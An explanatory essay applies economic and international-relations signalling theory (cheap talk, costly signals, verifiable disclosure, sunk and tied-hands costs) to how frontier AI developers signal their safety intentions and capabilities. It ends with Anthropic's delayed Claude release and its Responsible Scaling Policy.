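# Costly and verifiable signals of intent and capability in frontier AI development

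## What makes a signal believable

Companies and states developing frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, can use costly and verifiable signals to get others to believe what they say about their plans and abilities. A costly signal is a statement or action by which the sender gives up or risks something, so that an actor who does not mean it would be less willing to send it. A verifiable signal is evidence that an observer can check directly and that nobody could produce if the claim were false. Economists developed both ideas in the 1970s and 1980s in studies of job applicants and sellers of goods, and scholars of international relations adopted costly signals to study threats and promises between states. It is still unclear whether either kind of signal can be reliable enough in AI for a regulator or rival government to depend on.

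Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability of their time. A developer makes one in a training run, the computation that produces the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Outsiders see very little of this. A customer who uses the finished model over the internet sees its answers, but not how large the run was, which checkpoints the staff tested or what they found.

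The developer does know these things, and it gains if others believe a flattering version of them. A company that convinces regulators of its caution may face lighter rules, and one that convinces investors of its technical lead may raise more money, whether or not the story is true. The same company may want to look strong to customers and harmless to a government that is considering restrictions. Such statements get a response at the highest level of government. *When Models Are So Capable They Can’t Be Released* (2026), a notice from the law firm Paul, Weiss about a column by one of its partners, describes an executive order and a national security memorandum that the US administration issued after Anthropic's public statements about its Claude Mythos Preview model. But the audience knows about these incentives too. As Quek (2020) puts it in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a person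 cannot credibly reveal what she privately knows when others know that she has a reason to bluff.

Honest developers suffer from this along with their audience. In 2024, before that year's US presidential election, Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argued that the problem was urgent because of what distrust does to safety. A company or a military that cannot tell whether its rivals are taking precautions has a reason to skimp on its own, for fear of falling behind. If it could see that the others were playing safe, it could more easily afford to do the same. "Benign", for Brundage, means posing no significant danger to third parties, and he asks that outsiders have high confidence on four points:

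- The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable someone else to cause one, or guard its technology so poorly that a thief could.
- Its statements about how it evaluates and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about how people use its technology, and about the limits on that use, are complete and accurate.
- It has no current plan to harm others, and a change of plan would show early enough for others to act.

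In his judgement no testing that companies had done before a release came close to this bar.

A developer may not know whether its next model is dangerous, and then no improvement in communication will help. A careless reading of the argument misses this, because it assumes that the systems are benign and only the proof is missing. Brundage's request is more useful when read as a call for tests that a safe developer can pass and a dangerous one will fail. Signalling theory is largely about when such tests exist.

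### When talk is enough

Economists use the word *type* for the hidden fact about a sender that observers want to learn, such as whether a developer is careful or reckless. Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is true. Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be believable. In their example, a firm called Rayco has to place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, Rayco can believe her when she says which one suits her, because a lie would hurt her too. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing from her claim to have high ability, because she would make it either way.

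On most safety questions, AI developers are in Sally's second position, because careful and reckless ones alike want regulators to think them careful. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general result that cheap talk cannot change the audience's response when every type prefers the same response. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when interests partly overlap, a sender can credibly report the rough range in which the truth lies, though not the exact value, and that communication improves as the two sides' preferences become more alike. A developer and a regulator who want to avoid the same accident can probably tell each other something useful about it, even if the developer slants the details.

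Statements about plans are harder to believe because the speaker can change the plan after speaking. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such statements. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. In an example they take from the game theorist Robert Aumann, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Artemis's promise to hunt stag is self-committing because, if Calliope believes it, Artemis does best by keeping it. It is not self-signalling, because Artemis would want Calliope to hunt stag even if Artemis herself planned to hunt rabbits, since she would then get 8 instead of 7.

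Farrell and Rabin suspect that talking would still help the two hunters a good deal. They do not expect it to help in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a promise to cooperate fails both tests. When one AI developer tells another "We will slow down if you do", their situation could resemble either the hunters' or the prisoner's dilemma. The promise's worth depends on whether a developer that saw its rival slow down would prefer to slow down too.

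### Spence's job market and a delay for testing

When talk is not believable, a sender can do something that a dishonest sender would not. The modern theory of such signals starts with *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In its model, an employer cannot observe how productive applicants are. Group I applicants will produce 1 and Group II applicants will produce 2. Education teaches them nothing of value to the employer, but it costs them money and effort, and it costs the less productive group more. The cost of *y* units of education is *y* for a Group I applicant and *y*/2 for a Group II applicant.

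Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A Group I applicant gets 1 without education and 2 − *y*\* with it, so they don't get educated if *y*\* is above 1. A Group II applicant gets 2 − *y*\*/2 with education, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. For any requirement between 1 and 2, only the productive applicants get educated, and each round of hiring confirms the employer's belief that education goes with productivity. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types choose different actions, so the action reveals the type.

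Spence's critical assumption is that education costs less for people who have the quality the employer is looking for. If it cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it, however expensive the education was. Spence even finds stable outcomes in which everybody buys the education because lacking it would count against them, and it conveys no information. Economists call this pooling. An industry in which every company publishes a safety policy because a missing one would look bad may be in the same condition.

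The same arithmetic applies to a developer that delays a release in order to test a model. (The numbers here are invented.) Each week of delay costs a careful developer 10 and a reckless one 25, perhaps because the careful one would have spent much of that time on testing anyway. Either of them gains 100 if outsiders believe that it is careful. Outsiders treat a delay of *d* weeks as the mark of a careful developer. The reckless developer stays away if its loss exceeds the prize, and the careful one goes ahead if its loss does not:

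$$25d > 100 \quad \text{and} \quad 10d \le 100, \quad \text{so} \quad 4 < d \le 10.$$

| Delay | Careful developer's net gain | Reckless developer's net gain | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | +70 | +25 | Both |
| 5 weeks | +50 | −25 | Only the careful one |
| 12 weeks | −20 | −200 | Neither |

At three weeks, the reckless developer pays 75 for something worth 100, so it copies the careful one and outsiders cannot tell them apart. At twelve weeks, even the careful developer would pay 120 for the same prize, so no one takes this most expensive option and it reveals nothing. The reckless developer breaks even at exactly four weeks and might copy, while the careful one breaks even at exactly ten, where the example assumes that it goes ahead. Spence describes the same problem for education available only in amounts of one unit or three, where one is too little to distinguish anybody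 and three costs more than anybody will pay. If the only available tests took three weeks or twelve, the careful developer could not set itself apart, even though delay costs it less.

What each developer stands to gain from being believed matters as much as what it gives up to send the signal. Suppose two developers each lose 10 for every week they delay. If both value outsiders' belief at 100, no delay can distinguish them. If the reckless one values it at only 50, any delay of more than five weeks and up to ten can. Game Theory 101, a teaching site, explains economic sanctions in the same way: they hurt the state that imposes them, and a state that cares little about the issue will not accept the loss. If the reckless developer gains more from being believed than the other does, there may be no delay that works.

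Every delay inside the window separates the developers equally well, so waiting longer than the minimum burdens the careful developer without improving the signal. Sobel describes a refinement of the theory that selects the shortest delay that separates them, which here is a little over four weeks. Even that delay can leave careful developers worse off than if nobody could signal. The careful developer keeps about 60 of its 100. Without signalling, outsiders would treat every developer as average, and their trust would presumably be worth 100 multiplied by the share of developers that are careful. By Spence's general formula, the careful developer gains from signalling only if reckless developers make up more than 10/25, or 40%, of the industry. If nine in ten developers are careful, each careful one ends up with about 60 instead of the 90 it would have had without signalling.

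Testing finds faults, so the weeks spent on it are useful in themselves, unlike education in Spence's basic model. But that usefulness can weaken the signal. Spence notes that if education is productive enough relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may no longer distinguish anyone. Similarly, a test that every developer would run for commercial reasons is good for safety but is weak evidence of which developers are careful.

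A signal also becomes less believable when it gets easier to imitate. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models senders who can produce costly work by hand or with AI. In some cases, the weaker type uses AI while the stronger type still works by hand. This narrows the stronger type's cost advantage and can lead to pooling. If AI agents did enough of the testing to halve the reckless developer's loss to 12.5 a week, but the careful developer's loss stayed the same, the shortest delay that separates them would double from four weeks to eight.

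Spence's employer can also correct its beliefs between rounds of hiring by watching its recruits work. An AI regulator lacks this advantage because it deals with only a handful of frontier developers, and the accidents that would expose a reckless one may be rare. A mistaken belief about what a given delay means could therefore last for years. But Spence assumes that applicants enter the market too seldom for a reputation for honest signalling to be worth building. An AI company that releases new models every few months has more reason to protect such a reputation.

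All this assumes that outsiders can see the delay and know that the staff spent it on testing. A company could describe an ordinary engineering delay as a safety measure. Costly signals usually depend on some fact that the audience must be able to check, whether the sender takes the loss immediately, later, or only if it breaks its word.

### Evidence that others can check

A sender that can prove its claim has less need to make a sacrifice to be believed. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and a hundred apples, but only the seller knows how many. He can withhold information but cannot lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly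 six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

The same reasoning holds for many sellers at once. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains this argument, known as unravelling, which dates to the economist Paul Milgrom's 1981 work. Suppose that disclosure is voluntary and a regulator can verify how many of ten standard safety tests a developer has run. The developer that ran all ten shows its records. Any developer still silent must then have run at most nine, so the one that ran nine gains by showing its records too. The same then applies to the one that ran eight, and so on, until silence means that a developer ran none. Sobel describes a setting in which cheap talk reveals nothing and costly signals reveal the truth but waste resources, whereas verifiable information is disclosed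 voluntarily.

AI companies do not disclose everything, and the theory offers several reasons. One is that unravelling needs an audience that knows the sender has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Similarly, if an AI company finds a dangerous ability in a model and says nothing, outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company that never tested for one. If a rule required every company to run the test, outsiders would know that a silent company had run it, even if the rule let companies decide whether to publish the results.

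The argument also holds only if the audience agrees on what counts as good news. Proof that a model can break into computer systems might please an investor and alarm a regulator, so a company unsure which reaction will be stronger may prefer to say nothing.

Developers may also have innocent reasons for silence. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors report about the AI they offer to public bodies, finds that voluntary disclosures are shaped by legal risk, competitive pressure, vendors' dependence on other firms' models and their limited understanding of how their own systems work. Brundage adds that disclosing the information needed to show that a system is benign may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same tension between openness for signalling and norms of privacy and security.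 An omission from a safety report is therefore weaker evidence of bad news than a seller's failure to label a box of apples. It would be stronger evidence if developers could prove the particular fact without revealing other information, because most of the innocent reasons for silence would no longer apply.

Many statements by AI companies lie somewhere between cheap talk and proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from one to the other, along which the consequences for the liar become more severe. A false sentence in a published safety report can bring lawsuits and embarrassment, but only if someone is able to find out that it is false.

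### Intent, capability and past conduct

How well a claim can be checked depends largely on its subject, and claims about intent are the hardest to check because they concern choices the sender has yet to make. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which adapts signalling games to competition between states over powerful AI, defines a state's type as whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate another state's sovereignty. Inspectors cannot determine this from documents or machines, and a government that is sincere today may have different leaders by the time it gains such an advantage. Observers have to infer intent from what the sender gives up. Brundage's condition on intent allows for this uncertainty by asking for early and visible signs of a change of plan, rather than proof that the plan will never change.

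Tests of present capability are much better at showing that a model has a capability than at showing that it lacks one. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she has at least a certain level of skill by playing at her best. She cannot prove that she has no more, since a listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. Likewise, a developer can demonstrate that its model finds flaws in software by letting it find some, but will have a much harder time demonstrating that the model cannot find them. Unravelling therefore works for claims that a model has a capability but largely fails for claims that it lacks one, which are the claims a regulator usually wants to verify.

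Past conduct, such as how many FLOP a training run used or which tests the staff carried out, is useful as a signal because nobody can change it afterwards. Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can alter, from indices, which a person cannot, and he counts a person's past record as an index. A company can still falsify its account of that record or leave things out. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an earlier report that Brundage co-wrote, recommended third-party audits and audit trails, which are logs of the important steps in developing and deploying a system, so that outsiders could hold developers to account.

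Six years later, a basic link of this kind was still missing. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary customer access were generally not enough to verify that a provider was serving the model it had evaluated. The finding is about conduct, but it also weakens claims about capability, because test results describe the product only if the tested model is the one customers use. Brundage had listed a lab deceptively choosing which model to show its auditors among the abuses that whistleblowers might one day report.

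One sentence in a company's safety report can combine claims about past actions, capability and intent: staff tested the model for help with biological weapons, the model gave none of value, and the company will repeat the tests before its next release. An auditor with the logs could confirm that the tests took place. She could also rerun them, but a better tester might still get more out of the model. She would have nothing to inspect for the promise about the next release.

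## Four kinds of cost a signal can carry

A promise about a future release is believable only to the extent that the developer gives something up to make it or would lose something by breaking it. It also matters when the loss occurs, and whether it occurs even if the developer keeps its word. Political scientists worked out these distinctions mainly for governments that threaten war, but AI developers and governments more often need to convince others that they will hold back, which is harder.

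### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes how a leader can make a threat or commitment believable by sinking costs or tying hands. The sender bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later, as when a leader mobilises troops. The sender bears a tied-hands cost later, and only if it breaks its word, as when voters punish a leader for abandoning a public threat.

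A government that burns a billion dollars incurs a sunk cost, which gives it no more reason to fight than it had before. Observers believe its threat because a government that cared little about the dispute would have kept the money. Tying hands instead makes backing down worse than it was. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts how the economist Thomas Schelling proposed in the 1950s that a state can make a commitment believable by making it impossible or far too costly to go back on. Both mechanisms have counterparts in Spence's economics. Education in his job market is a sunk cost, while a seller's warranty ties hands, since it costs the seller nothing unless the goods fail.

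In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who intends to carry out a threat loses nothing by tying their hands, and so has every reason to tie them as tightly as possible. A half-hearted threat therefore suggests that the leader may not carry it out. An AI developer could raise the same suspicion by promising to test its models "where practicable" when it could have promised to test all of them.

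### Installment costs and reducible costs

Quek noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when the sender incurs them and in whether they depend on what the sender does next. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of cost.

| | The sender pays whatever it does later | Keeping its word spares or repays the sender |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays at once** | Sunk cost: burning money | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters |
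| **Pays later** | Installment cost: maintaining a foreign base | Tied-hands cost: making a public threat |

An installment cost is a price that the sender will pay in the future, whatever it does later. Quek's example is a nuclear base that the United States builds in another country to show that it would defend that country. The construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost, which he estimates at about $260 million a year for a base with 20 warheads. Observers have to judge an installment cost by what they expect to happen, and they may doubt that the sender will keep paying. Quek therefore separates costs that the sender could stop paying from costs that it cannot escape, perhaps because dismantling the base would cost more than keeping it. A sender that could stop paying may also need to tie its hands, so that stopping would carry a cost of its own.

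A reducible cost is one that the sender incurs immediately but can recover by keeping its word. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters recovers some of the expense if it does go to war, because fewer of its civilians die. This is true even if the shelters don't improve its chance of winning. A government can also buy weapons in advance that it would need for the war anyway, or raise taxes for defence and accept the political damage now, expecting voters to credit its foresight if war comes.

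Real signals usually mix these costs. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, an installment cost because it would be expensive and risky to maintain, and warned Americans of "many months of sacrifice". On the same day he announced the evacuation of military families from the US base at Guantanamo, which Quek counts as a reducible cost because it would make a war less terrible for the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to propose a peaceful settlement just after he received a report that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties.

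When a sender will be tempted to break a promise, the columns of the table matter more than the rows. Suppose, in an invented example, that a developer promises not to release its next model until outsiders have tested it. The promise carries a cost of 60, and a reckless developer would gain 40 by releasing early. If the cost is sunk or comes in installments, the reckless developer bears it either way, so breaking the promise still leaves it 40 better off. If the cost is tied-hands, the developer bears the 60 only if it releases early, which outweighs the gain of 40, so even a reckless developer waits. A fully reducible cost has the same effect, because the developer bears the 60 up front and recovers it only by waiting. If early release were worth 80, none of the four kinds of cost would deter a reckless developer.

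Sunk and installment costs can therefore work only by sorting senders, as education does in Spence's model. Tied-hands and reducible costs can also restrain a reckless developer that has made the promise. When they do, outsiders can rely on that promise even if they never learn the developer's type.

The difference between tied-hands and reducible costs matters because someone has to impose a tied-hands cost after the sender breaks its commitment, and may not do so. With a reducible cost, the sender has already spent the money and doesn't get it back if it breaks its commitment.

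### How people judge the four kinds

Quek tested all four kinds in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Each participant then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the reducible version with a cost of 10, for example, X had incurred the full cost and would recover all of it if it carried out the threat, but none if it did not. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings. The *p*-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the cost had no effect on people's judgement.

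| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Rise from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 (*p* = 0.035) |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 (*p* = 0.147) |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 (*p* < 0.001) |

Quek concludes that every kind of cost can make a threat more credible when the cost is high, but that only reducible costs do so when it is low. The evidence for installment costs is weak. People found the high-cost version more credible than the low-cost one (*p* = 0.040), but the difference between the high-cost and no-cost versions could easily be due to chance. Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

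The result for reducible costs also needs careful interpretation. Threats with no cost should be equally credible whichever kind of cost they lack, but their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high sunk, tied-hands or installment cost, so the wording of the scenarios must have influenced people a good deal. Reducible costs show the steepest rise partly because they start from the lowest score. At a cost of 2, the threat with a reducible cost scored slightly below the one with tied hands, and at 10 the two were almost level. The experiments show that a small reducible cost made a threat more credible than no cost did, while small costs of the other kinds did not. They are much weaker evidence that a government choosing among the four should prefer reducible costs.

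Surveys like this measure how an audience interprets a signal when it is told exactly what the signal cost. They don't test whether that cost would have deterred dishonest senders. An earlier study by Quek (2016) examined both senders and receivers by having people play a signalling game. Players he assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal carried information. But players who received the signal were no more likely to back down than players who received none.

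Experiments on ordinary people may not show how governments respond to signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) partly addresses this concern with an experiment on decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the leaders thought a country was, as they did for the public. But a politician reading a short scenario alone lacks a government's intelligence reports, competing departments and long history with the sender. Real governments also aren't told that a signal cost 10 out of 10. Outsiders who wanted to know what a safety measure had cost an AI company would often have to rely on the company's own figures.

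Evidence on what governments do suggests that pure sunk costs are rare. Altman and Quek (2024) asked whether states burn money to show resolve, and Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, reports that they found reducible costs to be far more common. Reich, a political scientist at Yale, proposes a rival theory that rejects more of the standard account. It predicts that resolved states will use neither sunk costs nor audience costs, and that others will take a state's investment in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation.

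### The four kinds applied to AI

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applied Quek's scheme to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that carry a cost for the sender if it backs down or fails to make good on a promise or threat. This definition fits tied-hands costs and, if read loosely, reducible costs. It does not fit sunk or installment costs, which senders bear equally whether or not they keep their word. Several of the brief's examples are hard to classify for a similar reason.

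Under tied hands, CSET lists policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI models. These belong there if somebody would notice a breach and make the sender suffer for it. For example, CSET warns that American statements about democratic AI could expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. But if a developer promises only to "test and evaluate" its models, without naming a test, a date or a result that would stop a release, it could hardly break the promise, so the promise is cheap talk. A promise to complete a particular test before release and publish the result would tie the developer's hands much more firmly.

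The examples of sunk costs are licensing and registration requirements and large investments in testing facilities. Licensing seems misplaced in this category. If the law requires every developer to hold a licence, careful and reckless developers will both apply, and outsiders learn only what the licensing authority has checked. If developers must renew the licence or undergo regular inspections, much of the expense is an installment cost. A licensing law may still be a signal from the government, which spends political capital to pass it, though a later government can repeal it.

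Like Quek's nuclear base, a testing facility has a sunk cost for construction and installment costs for operation. Part of the construction cost may also be reducible, because the facility is useful only to a developer that keeps its promise to test. But if a developer could also use the facility to make its next product more powerful, a reckless developer would lose little by building it.

CSET classes continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres, as installment costs. The upkeep of such tools fits this category if the developer cannot simply switch them off. But chip accounting is useful mainly for showing what a developer has done with its chips. It would be just as useful for that if it were free, though it would then be worthless as a costly signal. It can also help a developer tie its hands, since a promise to keep training runs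 below a certain size carries little risk if nobody can detect a larger one.

The brief's examples of reducible costs are building more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand better; helping to develop standards; and adopting alternative design principles. Under Quek's definition, the sender must recover the cost by keeping its word. A developer of an interpretable model might recover its investment through fewer faults and easier repairs even if it broke every safety promise it had made, in which case the model is an ordinary investment. The cost would be reducible if, for example, a regulator gave faster approval to models it could inspect and withdrew this advantage from developers that broke their commitments. Similarly, a company that helps write a standard may shape it to suit its own products and so recover its costs whether or not it is careful.

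Most of these difficulties come from assigning whole actions to Quek's kinds, which describe the separate costs an action carries. Classifying a cost requires knowing which promise the action supports, who pays, and what changes if the sender breaks the promise. The classification also depends on the date. CSET calls Anthropic's delayed release of its chatbot Claude an installment cost, but revenue that a company expects to lose when it announces a delay is a sunk cost once the delay is over. Such a delay can be expensive because, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, a significant fraction of the return on training a frontier model comes in the few months after release. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think of costs differently from governments and that not every signal is intentional, so an audience can misjudge both what an action cost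 and whether it was a message.

### Why promises to hold back are harder

In the theory, the sender usually wants to look willing to fight, and the dishonest sender is a weak state that would back down if challenged. A reassurance signal is meant to show that the sender will hold back, and the dishonest sender is a hostile state that will attack when it gets the chance. Many situations call for both kinds of signal. Schelling pointed out that "stop or I'll shoot" also has to convey that the speaker won't shoot if the other person stops.

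Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder, partly because it is costly even for honest senders. A resolved state loses nothing by making a public threat, because it means to carry out the threat. Money spent on weapons is a reducible cost for such a state, because the weapons are useful if it fights. A peaceful state has fewer attractive options. It can cut its forces, pass up easy expansion, sign an arms control agreement, or buy defensive weapons when offensive ones would be more efficient. Each can leave it more exposed to the state it is reassuring or to a third state. If strong signals are too dangerous even for peaceful states, they will send only weak ones. Hostile states can copy those, as the reckless developer could copy a three-week delay.

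AI developers face a similar difficulty, because a company that stops a training run to reassure one rival also falls behind all the others, however good its intentions. Measures that require less sacrifice may reveal less. In Yoder's account of defensive weapons, a peaceful state loses nothing by buying only these when they are also the more efficient choice, but many hostile states would buy them too. Protecting a model's weights from theft is probably a signal of this sort, since even a reckless company doesn't want its product stolen.

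Reassurance is even harder when power is shifting. A rising state that behaves well may be peaceful, or it may be waiting until it is strong enough to stop. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, when American observers knew that good behaviour would help China keep growing whatever it intended to do later. Shifts in power have the opposite effect on threats, because a rising state that is willing to fight today will be more willing once it is stronger. An AI company that needs a government's goodwill while it catches up with its competitors has reason to cooperate, so outsiders may learn little from its cooperation about how it would act in the lead.

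A sender's motive can also be unclear. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States cares about some of these much more than others. A state has reason to say honestly which issue it values most if it wants concessions, but to name whichever motive worries the audience least if it wants to seem harmless. Cooperative behaviour can be just as ambiguous, since a government that stops its companies from selling their best models abroad may be guarding against misuse or protecting its own industry.

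A failure to cooperate does not prove bad intentions either. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not easily tell whether the protectionist United States opposed an open world economy or was content to let Britain maintain one. Similarly, a small AI company that contributes nothing to shared safety testing may be careless, or it may expect larger companies to do the testing.

Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible, and he suggests, among other things, that the audience change its own behaviour. If a state takes limited precautions against a rising power whatever that power does, the power gains less from pretending to have benign intentions, because it will meet some opposition even if the pretence succeeds. A regulator could similarly keep a basic set of inspections for every developer, including those it trusts.

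### Whether audiences punish broken promises

A public promise ties a government's hands only if somebody would punish it for breaking the promise. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. A government that keeps its word doesn't incur the penalty, so such promises would be an easy way for an honest government to reassure others. *Audience Cost for Conflict Escalation after Pledging Restraint* (2025), a conference paper on a survey experiment in China, distinguishes Type I costs, for failing to carry out a threat, from Type II costs, for escalating a conflict after a pledge of restraint.

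Scholars disagree about how much audience costs matter even for threats. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had played a crucial part in any of them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with 1,404 people in the United States. Audience costs can work as a signal only if the other side notices them, and people in the threatened country recognised that the opposing leader would be penalised for backing down. It made no difference whether that leader ran a democracy or a dictatorship.

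The first doubt about promises of restraint is whether voters would want to punish a leader for breaking one. *Demonstrating Restraint* questions whether Americans would turn on a leader who broke a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from the breach. Yoder argues that publics generally value a reputation for resolve and are more willing to punish concessions than toughness. Experiments by Jack Levy and colleagues in 2015 and by Quek in 2017 suggested that promises of restraint could tie a leader's hands, but Yoder reports that a later study failed to replicate their results. He also objects that both experiments simulated an acute crisis, in which an assurance accompanies a threat, whereas a rising state has to reassure others for years and under successive leaders.

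One reply is that foreigners may punish a state for conduct that its own voters would forgive. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 American adults about relations between China and Japan. A country that broke a commitment to peace lost reputation with the respondents, especially if it was a rival. But they still wanted to cooperate with it on matters of mutual concern, which limits the harm the lost reputation would do. Allies might impose a heavier penalty, since a state that breaks its word to one partner may do so to another. Yoder expects this to work only if the allies are important to the state, could credibly leave it and disapprove of what it did. They may not disapprove if the victim is a common rival.

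Some of the audiences an AI company answers to may not want it to keep a promise of restraint. Investors could welcome a release that broke a safety commitment if it brought in revenue, much as a hawkish public could welcome a broken promise to an enemy. Employees or customers might object, but they would have to learn of the breach and care enough to leave. A company can also sign a contract that a court will enforce, which rival states mostly cannot do. If the contract required damages for releasing an untested model, a company that kept its word would owe nothing, and the penalty would not depend on public anger. Somebody would still have to prove the breach.

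Reducible costs could serve some of the same purpose between states. Quek's examples reward a state for fighting, while *Demonstrating Restraint* applies the idea in reverse, so that a state recovers its costs by holding back. For instance, a state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its commitment. This would not depend on voters being angry about the breach or on foreign governments having influence over the state. But governments have little experience with such arrangements, and the assets would have to be worth more than what the state could gain by breaking its word.

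## How AI companies signal their intentions

AI companies have tried to show good intentions mainly by delaying products, publishing safety promises and calling for the industry to slow down. To judge such a signal, outsiders need to know what the company gave up, whether a company that cared little about safety would have given up the same, and whether anyone outside can check that the company did what it said. Most well-documented cases come from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

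### The delayed release of Claude

Anthropic says it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, reports that the company had about 50 employees at the time and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after his decision, and the race began anyway. Anthropic started to deploy Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

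CSET's brief on costly signals held up Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot as an example for other companies. The brief interpreted the delay as giving up revenue to show that Anthropic would avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to spur. TIME puts the likely loss at billions of dollars, but that figure relies on hindsight, and what a costly signal reveals about the sender depends on the loss the sender expected at the time. Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and fortune, but in mid-2022 nobody could count on chatbots becoming such a large business.

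A small company indifferent to safety might also have waited, because it lacked the staff or the computers to serve the public. The end of the delay fits both explanations too, because once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by waiting and could see how much money it was missing. Outsiders could not easily tell which explanation was right, since most of what they knew about the decision came from Anthropic. TIME reports that many people in AI safety nonetheless took the delay as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money, and trusted Amodei more than other executives who issued similar warnings. Amodei told the magazine that the decision was "not totally clear-cut".

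Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board when it came out in October 2023. Futurism, drawing on the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an email that he had reprimanded her because the paper put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker account in which a source familiar with the events says that Altman then met directors one by one to get Toner replaced, and that when they compared notes they concluded he had misrepresented some of their views. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The board dismissed him in November, but he returned after four and a half days, and Toner lost her seat. Insiders told the Times that the conflict had been building for a long time, so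 the paper was only one cause.

Altman's reaction suggests that a reputation for caution is valuable to an AI company, which gives even careless companies a reason to want one. It also shows that people who judge such signals can face a backlash. Toner's praise for Anthropic was more believable because it went against the interests of the company she helped oversee, but other insiders may have learned to keep such opinions to themselves.

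### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic explained the delay, it also said that it planned to make commitments that outsiders could read and understand. It would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. In the original text, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies.

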